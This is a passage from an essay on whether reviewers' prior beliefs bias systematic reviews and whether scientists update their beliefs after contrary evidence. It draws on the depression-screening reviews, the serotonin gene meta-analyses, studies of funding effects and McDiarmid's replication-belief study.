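|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviews | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the Cochrane review | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the Task Force review | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The trials that only the Task Force included were much more favourable to screening. We would see this if its reviewers had picked trials for their results, but the difference could also come from what the trials tested. Three of the five trials rated ++ in the last row tested whole programmes of depression care, in which screening was at most one part. A programme that also helps doctors to treat depression should do more for patients than a questionnaire alone.

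### The two trials that mattered most

Goodyear-Smith and colleagues traced the disagreement about treatment mainly to two trials, one by Wells and colleagues and one by Lewis and colleagues.

The Wells trial had the most weight in the Task Force's analysis. All 1,356 of its patients had already screened positive for depression. Some clinics gave their usual care, and their doctors did not know which patients were in the trial. The other clinics learned which patients had screened positive and ran a programme offering medication or psychological treatment. Patients in the programme received better care, had better mental health and were more likely to stay in work. The Cochrane reviewers excluded the trial as a "complex quality improvement programme." Their objection is reasonable because the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from identifying the patients and how much from the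 programme.

The Lewis trial had the most weight in the Cochrane analysis, at 37.5%. The Cochrane reviewers recorded that 125 of 227 screened patients received treatment, compared with 100 of 227 in the control group. The Task Force reviewers left the trial out of this calculation, saying its report did not contain the necessary figures. Lewis and colleagues had reported only the average number of psychiatric drug prescriptions per patient, which was 0.55 with screening and 0.44 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

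Goodyear-Smith and colleagues could not work out where the Cochrane figures came from. Multiplication may explain them, since 227 × 0.55 is about 125 and 227 × 0.44 is about 100. The Cochrane reviewers seem to have counted prescriptions as patients, although one patient can have several.

If so, their mistake made screening look better. It turned a negligible difference into 55% of patients against 44%, which would be statistically significant by itself. One would expect the opposite from reviewers distorting the data to fit a belief that screening doesn't work.

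It also casts doubt on part of the case study. Goodyear-Smith and colleagues write that the Lewis trial changed the Cochrane result from favouring screening to opposing it. But more of the screened patients received treatment in that trial, so adding it could not have turned the average against screening. The team may have misread the chart, because the Cochrane review reported a borderline increase in treatment among screened patients.

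### Different beliefs or different questions

Goodyear-Smith and colleagues suggest that the reviewers expected a particular answer before they started and that this expectation guided their choices. They call this a form of confirmation bias but present it only as a hypothesis. They didn't ask the reviewers what they had believed.

Their main clue is that each group kept reaching the same conclusion with different sets of trials. But a team that repeats a review will usually keep much of its earlier approach, so Gilbody's three reviews are not three independent signs of bias. The evidence Gilbody and colleagues reviewed in 2001 had also given them an honest reason to doubt screening by 2005.

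The two groups ended up disagreeing little. In 2008 Gilbody and colleagues concluded that questionnaires alone have little or no effect, and that screening was not justified without organisational changes. In 2009 the Task Force recommended screening where staff were available to support patients' care, and recommended against routine screening where they were not. Much of the dispute seems to have been about whether "screening" means a questionnaire or a questionnaire plus organised care.

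Belief could still have influenced how each group defined the question. A reviewer who expects screening to help may count follow-up care as part of screening, while a sceptic may want to test the questionnaire alone. But practical concerns, such as what a health service was thinking of buying, could have led to the same definitions, and we can't tell from the published reviews which it was.

Goodyear-Smith and colleagues chose this case because they already knew how sharply the reviews disagreed, so it doesn't show how common such disputes are. They propose that reviewers declare, before they begin, what result they expect. Cochrane could easily add this declaration to the protocols it already requires. If hundreds of reviewers made one, researchers could check whether those who expect a benefit write different eligibility criteria from those who don't, though declaring a bias would not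 remove it.

### Criteria written after the results are known

A dispute in genetics shows how much eligibility criteria can matter. Caspi and colleagues had reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of a serotonin transporter gene. *Triangulating meta-analyses* (Taylor and Munafò, 2016) describes three attempts to pool the studies that followed. Two teams accepted only studies that closely matched the original and found no good evidence for the claim. A third, led by Karg, accepted 54 studies covering many kinds of stress, from childhood abuse to hurricanes, and found strong evidence for it.

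Karg's team also used a different statistical method, but when they applied it to the studies that the other two teams had used, they found no effect either. They found an effect only when they chose studies using their broader criteria.

Both approaches are defensible. Strict criteria test whether Caspi's finding holds up, while broad ones test whether the gene affects how people respond to stress in general. But Karg's team chose their criteria after the stricter reviews had found no effect, and the teams that chose strict criteria could also have known the results of many of the studies. None of this shows that anyone chose criteria to get a particular result, but stating the criteria doesn't exclude that possibility.

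Taylor and Munafò tried to settle the matter by looking at how the significant p-values in Karg's collection were distributed. A real effect should produce many very small p-values. They found only weak evidence of this in 23 studies, and that evidence depended on the few smallest values. Munafò had led one of the two teams that found no effect, so he too had a position in the dispute.

### Funding is not the same as belief

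Some reviewers have a financial reason to prefer one answer. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews, most of them not systematic, in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998).

| Authors' ties to the tobacco industry | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

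The review's quality, date, topic and whether it was peer reviewed did not explain the difference. Few effects in this literature are nearly as large.

The table does not measure confirmation bias, because it would look the same whether or not belief played a part. Tobacco companies may have paid people to reach a conclusion they did not hold, in which case belief did not matter, or they may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write, in which case it did.

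Later studies have the same limitation. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* links funding and conflicts of interest to more favourable conclusions about cancer treatments, but an oncologist may take a company's money because she already thinks its drug works. To separate the effect of money from the effect of belief, researchers would need to know what reviewers believed before anyone paid them. Financial disclosures also won't identify a reviewer who has defended the same theory for 20 years without taking industry money.

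### Whether experts should write reviews

Oxman and Guyatt (1993), in *The science of reviewing research*, compared the quality of review articles with what their authors reported about themselves. The more expert the authors were, the worse their reviews tended to be. Oxman and Guyatt suggest this may be because experts had stronger prior opinions and spent less time on the work.

Oxman and Guyatt were among the few researchers to ask reviewers how strong their opinions were, but their results can't separate the effect of opinion from that of haste. A busy professor who writes an invited article quickly may search carelessly without favouring either side. They also measured how well each review was carried out, not whether its conclusions were right. The articles they studied came from a time when journals seldom asked for systematic methods, as Oxman's survey of editors had found.

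In *Content area experts as authors*, Gøtzsche and Ioannidis (2012) asked whether specialists help or harm systematic reviews. They had worked on meta-analyses with researchers who had run the original studies, and warned that such researchers tend to defend their own results and "see the meta-analysis as an opportunity to advance their views." Gøtzsche has also argued that a review team may not need subject experts at all, which a BMJ commentary calls controversial.

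Reviewers often judge their own work. Bastian (2019), in *Should we trust meta-analyses with meta conflicts of interest?*, describes a study of 95 reviews of psychological therapies. Thirty-four included research by at least one of the reviewers, and only two of those disclosed it. The odds of an overstated conclusion were about twice as high when reviewers had included their own studies, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.83 to 5.18, so there may be no difference. Uttley and Montgomery (2017), in *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, add that some reviewers, such as homeopaths and psychotherapists, have jobs that depend on the reputation of the treatment they are reviewing. This makes it almost impossible to separate their beliefs from their financial interests.

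The case for involving experts is that applying the selection rules takes judgment. For example, someone has to decide whether a trial of a depression care programme belongs with trials of a questionnaire, and a statistician who has never worked in a clinic may not see the problem. Experts may also know about trials that a search has missed.

The magnesium exercise gives some support to this view. The first ten trials suggested that magnesium reduced the odds of death by about a third, and most of the eight reviewers accepted this result. The two cardiologists did not, and they never recommended the treatment. One of the three most sceptical reviewers thought the benefit was implausibly large and probably reflected publication bias. The trial of 50,000 patients then found no benefit. Two cardiologists are too few to prove much, but their doubts turned out to be well founded, and a team that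 excluded specialists would not have heard them.

Bastian accepts that researchers have insider knowledge of their own studies, but thinks they should have no part in choosing studies for a review, setting the quality criteria or applying them. She doubts this leaves them much of a role. Karunananthan and colleagues used a narrower rule in their own review. Team members could not select, rate or extract data from any study they had written.

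That rule still lets experts define the question, and the two depression groups seem to have defined it differently. Taylor and Munafò propose either leaving reviews to methodologists or having researchers from opposing camps write them together. A joint review looks like the better option for disputed questions, because the team would have the experts' knowledge and each side could object to criteria that favoured the other. However, a joint review requires the two sides to agree on criteria, which some will never do.

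### Registered protocols

A reviewer who registers a protocol publishes her question, criteria and outcomes before she starts. This makes it harder for her to drop an outcome because she dislikes the result, or at least lets readers notice if she does.

Registration works only if researchers follow the plan or someone checks that they did. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pooled comparisons of research plans with the published papers, and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in their main outcome. Most of the evidence came from medical research in general, so the figure for systematic reviews could be higher or lower.

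A protocol can stop a reviewer from changing her criteria after she sees which studies meet them. But even if she follows it perfectly, she may have known most of the results when she wrote the criteria. Protocols should therefore offer more protection against bias on new questions than on old disputes, where prior beliefs are likely to be strongest.

### Second screeners and librarians

In many systematic reviews, two people screen the studies separately and then compare their decisions. Karunananthan and colleagues planned to do this and to have a third person settle any disagreements that remained after discussion. This method is very good at catching accidental mistakes. If each screener misses one in ten eligible studies at random, both will miss only about one in a hundred.

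A second screener helps much less when both screeners share a belief. Two colleagues who think that trials without a psychiatric interview are worthless will reject the same trials, and their perfect agreement will look like reliability. A second screener who disagreed with the first about such trials would provide a better check.

Librarians can help improve the search for studies. *Methodological quality of 100 recent systematic reviews of health-related outcome measurement instruments* concludes that more than half of the reviews it examined had probably missed important studies. For their review, Karunananthan and colleagues had one librarian help design the search and two others check it. A librarian with no stake in the answer should notice a query that favors one answer, such as "exercise benefits depression." But she will usually work from the question the reviewers give her, even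 if it is one-sided.

### Hiding authors and results

If reviewers' beliefs influence how they judge a study, hiding its results while they judge it should reduce that influence, as Mahoney proposed for referees. *Does blinding of readers affect the results of meta-analyses?* (Jesse Berlin, 1997) reports an experiment that repeated five published meta-analyses. Some readers used the original papers, and others used retyped versions that concealed the authors, institutions, journals and which group of patients had received which treatment, so that they could not easily tell which treatment had done better. The pooled results were almost the same in both conditions.

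This suggests that hiding such details makes little difference in an ordinary review. It is not strong evidence about reviewers with firm beliefs, because Berlin compared blinded readers with unblinded ones rather than believers with sceptics. The readers also applied criteria written by the original reviewers, so the experiment could not show whether those criteria were biased.

Blinding may have more effect on ratings of quality. In *Assessing the quality of reports of randomized clinical trials* (1996), 14 raters scored reports of research on pain, and those who could not see who had written them gave lower and more consistent scores. The other raters may have been impressed by famous names or journals, which is a different problem from favouring results they agreed with. *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions* also describes differences between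 blinded and unblinded judgments, but leaves open whether blinding is worth the time and resources it takes.

*The effects of blinding articles for quality assessment* describes a department that hid articles' results as well as their authors' names and called the process very time consuming. Blinding may also fail for well-known trials, where it matters most, because a specialist will often recognise them from their methods.

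### A second review by a different team

When a question is contentious, another team can repeat the whole review. Karunananthan and colleagues cite regular deworming for children, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had promoted. A Cochrane review found no important effect on the main outcomes, and many people disputed it. A separate team then reviewed the evidence for the Campbell Collaboration, a similar organisation for social policy, and reached the same conclusion. It is harder to blame a conclusion on reviewers' prejudices when two teams have reached it, unless both teams had the same prejudices.

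Repeating reviews is expensive, and researchers don't always do it where it would help. By one count, they had published 11 meta-analyses on whether statins prevent an irregular heartbeat after heart surgery, and the last nine added nothing new. They published ten more over the next three years.

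## Whether scientists change their minds after contrary results

A review can include every relevant trial and still have little effect if scientists read it without changing their minds. Most of the experiments described so far asked people to rate a study, which doesn't show whether they changed their minds. Readers can rate a study poorly and still move towards its conclusion, as they seem to have done with evidence on the death penalty, or they can praise its method and dismiss the result as a fluke.

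To measure acceptance, researchers have to ask people what they believe before and after seeing the evidence. They also need some idea of how much the evidence should change those beliefs, because weak evidence justifies only a small change.

### Before and after a large replication

*Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Alabama, examined how research psychologists' beliefs changed after replication results. Several large projects were repeating well-known studies, often in dozens of laboratories at once, and had not yet published their results. McDiarmid recruited psychologists, all graduate students or more senior, at conferences and through mailing lists.

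Each psychologist read short summaries of three original studies from a pool of 35. In one study, 180 people in the United States and Hong Kong marked on a map of an invented city where a person of high or low status might live. The Americans placed the high-status person further north, and the people in Hong Kong did the opposite. The psychologists estimated the true size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (larger than a tenth of a standard deviation).

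Twelve to 18 months later, they read a summary of the replication's results and answered again. The summary restated the original finding but not their earlier answers, so they could not simply repeat a number.

In the first phase, some participants, chosen at random, also read the researchers' plan for the replication, rated its quality and predicted what they would believe after each of six possible results. The others learned nothing about the replication until the second phase.

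The analysis includes 1,096 of the 1,820 psychologists who completed the first phase. The table shows their average estimate of how likely an effect was to be more than trivial. It separates cases in which the replication should have lowered a psychologist's confidence, given her initial beliefs, from those in which it should have raised it.

| | Should become less confident | Should become more confident |
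|---|---|---|
| Belief before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| Belief they predicted they would have | 31% | 70% |
| Belief after the replication | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 5% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their minds in the right direction, and they changed them more after disappointing results. When the replication did not support an effect, their confidence fell by 35 points, about 60% of the distance to the benchmark. When it did, their confidence rose by only 12 points, about 40% of the distance. If they had mainly been protecting published findings, their confidence should have changed less after the disappointing results than after the supportive ones.

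Participants also changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted. They ended up slightly less confident than predicted after contrary results and clearly more confident than predicted after supportive ones. McDiarmid had expected them to change less than predicted, because people would be more open-minded about imaginary results than about real ones.

A team including McDiarmid published the research in *Nature Human Behaviour* the same year. Like the thesis, the published paper reports that psychologists changed their beliefs less than the benchmark, but it also reports that they changed them about as much as they had predicted. According to a news item from UC Merced, a co-author's university, they were good at predicting how their beliefs would change (*Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study*, 2021). The thesis left out two of the replication projects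 because their results were not ready in time, so its figures may differ somewhat from the published ones.

### How demanding the benchmark was

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much scientists should change their minds. McDiarmid illustrates it with an imaginary psychologist who expects an effect of 0.25 standard deviations and is 85% sure that it is larger than 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Because the replication is much more precise than her own estimate, it should count for much more, and her confidence that the effect is larger than 0.1 should fall from 85% to 27%.

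This calculation assumes that the replication tested exactly the same effect as the original study. But in the replication of the map study, for example, most people clicked on a screen instead of marking a sheet of paper. If the psychologist thinks that such differences typically shift an effect by about 0.1 in either direction, then by the same method her confidence should fall only to about 61%. A small and reasonable doubt about whether two studies are comparable can therefore remove most of the change in confidence that the benchmark would otherwise require.

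McDiarmid tried to allow for such doubts by looking separately at cases in which psychologists had rated the replication as high in quality and only slightly different from the original. In these cases, the psychologists came closer to the benchmark but still fell short, ending at 17% instead of 4% after bad news and at 83% instead of 98% after good news. This check helps, but the psychologists gave their ratings after seeing the results, so some may have approved of a replication because it had already persuaded them. "Minor" differences can also matter a lot, as the calculation shows.

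The benchmark also represents each person's beliefs about the size of an effect as a bell curve. McDiarmid estimates that the shortfall would disappear only if the curves were about 2.75 times narrower, which would mean the psychologists were much surer of their estimates than their answers implied. The shortfall is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how much a reader should trust a replication.

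Even when scientists do change their minds too little, they may not be defending a belief. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* gave psychology researchers the results of four experiments that tested the same theory. Their belief in the theory rose with the number of significant results, as it should, but only about 2% of them combined the results as Bayes' rule requires. People drawing coloured chips from a bag, who had no theory to protect, also changed their minds too slowly, as Hahn and Harris noted.

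### Whether they protected the effects they liked

McDiarmid tested more directly for wishful thinking by asking the psychologists how much they wanted each finding to hold up, on a scale from 1 (strongly preferring that future research refute it) to 5 (strongly preferring that it support it). After contrary results, those who wanted a finding to be true lowered their confidence more than others did.

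This is less impressive than it sounds, because people who like a finding tend to start more confident in it, so their confidence has more room to drop. McDiarmid therefore also compared psychologists who started with the same confidence. Among them, each extra point on the scale of how much they wanted the finding to be true was associated with a final belief 2.2 points higher. Someone who strongly wanted it to be true would end up about 9 points above a colleague who started equally confident but strongly wanted it to be false.

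The difference is weak evidence of a small bias, though McDiarmid's discussion treats it as a null result. It was only just significant (p = 0.043), came from a comparison McDiarmid had not planned in advance, and was small compared with the average fall of 35 points. But few of these psychologists are likely to have had much at stake in where people place a stranger on a map. A researcher whose career rests on the effect might hold on to their belief in it much more firmly.

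The psychologists who made predictions had rated the replication's method before they knew its result, so McDiarmid could check whether they rated it lower afterwards. Those who had been most confident in an effect became hardly any more critical of a replication that went against it. Koehler, by contrast, found an agreement effect among parapsychologists and sceptics.

People who have already approved a method may find it awkward to condemn it later. The replication teams had also published their plans in advance and consulted the original researchers, so critics had less to object to. But the rating scale had only three points, so it could easily have missed a small change.

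Psychologists who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning changed their minds no more than other psychologists did. Psychologists who scored higher on intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong, changed their minds slightly more.

### Trainee teachers who marked down the evidence

Research on trainee teachers shows more clearly that people can rate science lower after reading contrary evidence and still move their beliefs towards that evidence. *The scientific impotence excuse in education* is named after the habit of deciding that science cannot answer a question after seeing unwelcome evidence on it. In an earlier study, trainee teachers read evidence that contradicted their opinion on whether making pupils repeat a school year works. They became more doubtful that science could study the question, but their opinions still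 moved towards the evidence. When the researchers repeated the study with 147 trainees, those who read contrary evidence again thought less of science's ability to study the question.

*Beliefs, evidence, and confirmation bias* (2026) reports an experiment on 311 German trainee teachers. They rated the quality of a study much lower when it contradicted their beliefs (d = −0.83). They mostly kept their beliefs but became slightly less certain of them (d = −0.16).

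The earlier change of mind therefore did not clearly recur. The small loss of certainty still matters for how researchers measure acceptance, because a questionnaire that records only which side someone is on will miss it, even though a person who goes from 90% to 80% sure has responded to the evidence.

The psychologists and the trainee teachers read different evidence, so we can't conclude that scientific training made the psychologists more open-minded. A replication with thousands of participants should change a reader's mind more than an ordinary study, regardless of training.

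### Finding out that a bias is smaller than expected

Another project tested scientists on a question about their own profession. Most social psychologists are politically liberal, and they disagree about whether this affects their research. Orly Eitan and colleagues published the test in 2018, and *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* (Viganola, Eitan and colleagues, 2018) describes its methods.

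In one study, 2,560 people recruited online rated 306 conference abstracts on political topics. The abstracts offered explanations of conservatives more often than of liberals and described conservatives more negatively. Liberal and conservative raters both saw these differences, so the raters' own politics probably did not produce them.

Before releasing the results, the team asked 198 volunteers to predict them. All but 13 of the volunteers worked in academia, mostly in psychology or sociology.

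| Difference between conservatives and liberals | Average prediction (d) | Result (d) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the abstracts tried to explain them | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| How negatively the abstracts described them | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The volunteers were right about the direction of both differences but overestimated their size. They answered the same questions about political bias in science before and after seeing the results. On average, they took a more moderate view of how biased the field was afterward.

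This is a fairly easy test of open-mindedness because the average volunteer only had to accept that a difference was smaller than expected, which is much easier than accepting that it does not exist. Even if the average response shifted, some volunteers may not have changed their minds at all, possibly including those most convinced that political bias exists or those most convinced that it does not.

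The volunteers also gave both sets of answers in one sitting, which usually took less than 15 minutes. They could probably guess that a reasonable person should respond to the result, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. Viganola and colleagues did not calculate how much the volunteers should have changed their opinions, so the survey cannot show whether they changed them enough.

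### When the evidence itself is mixed

A large replication usually gives a fairly clear answer, but much of the research that scientists disagree about does not. McDiarmid cites a 2012 study in which Panagiotou and Ioannidis compared how experts interpreted a meta-analysis whose studies had conflicting results. Researchers who had published significant results on the question were more likely than specialists in research methods to believe in a strong association.

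Researchers can interpret the same meta-analysis differently when its results are mixed. *Circulating insulin-like growth factor peptides and prostate cancer risk* pooled 42 studies of a growth-promoting protein in the blood. Higher levels were associated with a moderately higher risk of prostate cancer (odds ratio 1.21), but results varied widely, and prospective studies found weaker associations than retrospective ones. A researcher who had found a strong association might attribute the weaker ones to poor measurement, while a methodologist might trust the prospective studies more and conclude that the association was slight.

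The gap that Panagiotou and Ioannidis found is what one would expect if researchers interpret mixed evidence in favour of their own results, but it does not show that either group refused to change its mind. The researchers may have started out much more confident than the methodologists and lost some of that confidence, and they may have had good reasons for it. Methodologists may also be unusually sceptical, since much of their work is finding faults in other people's studies.

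In their experiment on magnesium after heart attacks, Shrier and colleagues gave eight reviewers the trials in stages and asked the same questions after each stage. After the first ten trials, five reviewers recommended the treatment. Once they had seen the full set, which included the very large trial that found no benefit, three reviewers had become more negative about magnesium, four had not changed their minds and one had become more positive. Four still recommended it.

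Those four had a reasonable defence, because one of the two standard ways of pooling the trials still showed a benefit. Some had also limited their recommendation to patients who were not receiving clot-dissolving drugs. Eight reviewers are too few to show how common such persistence is, but the experiment shows how an expert can read a very large contrary trial and find a reason not to change their mind.

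### Changing an answer and changing one's work

The psychologists in McDiarmid's study volunteered for a survey about how they respond to evidence, and about a quarter of those who completed the first phase did not accept the invitation to the second. Those who returned may have been more interested in replication than their colleagues, and more willing to be persuaded by it. McDiarmid also suspects that many guessed the purpose of the study and may have tried to appear unbiased. Both problems would make psychologists in general look more open-minded than they are. Participants also read short summaries instead of full papers, which could have had the opposite effect by hiding weaknesses in the original studies.

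In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons asked scientists who were running replications what they believed before collecting any data, after seeing their own results, and after seeing every laboratory's results. Comparing the second and third answers can show whether scientists trust their own data more than equally good data from someone else, which a survey of readers cannot show.

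It is also much easier to say in a survey that one is now only 28% sure of an effect than to abandon a line of research, rewrite a lecture or withdraw a grant proposal. Paul von Hippel found that refuted papers are still cited more than their failed replications, which suggests that changes of mind do not always reach the published literature. But some of the scientists who cite a refuted paper may never have heard of the replication. McDiarmid showed the replication to every participant, whereas most scientists would have to come across it themselves.
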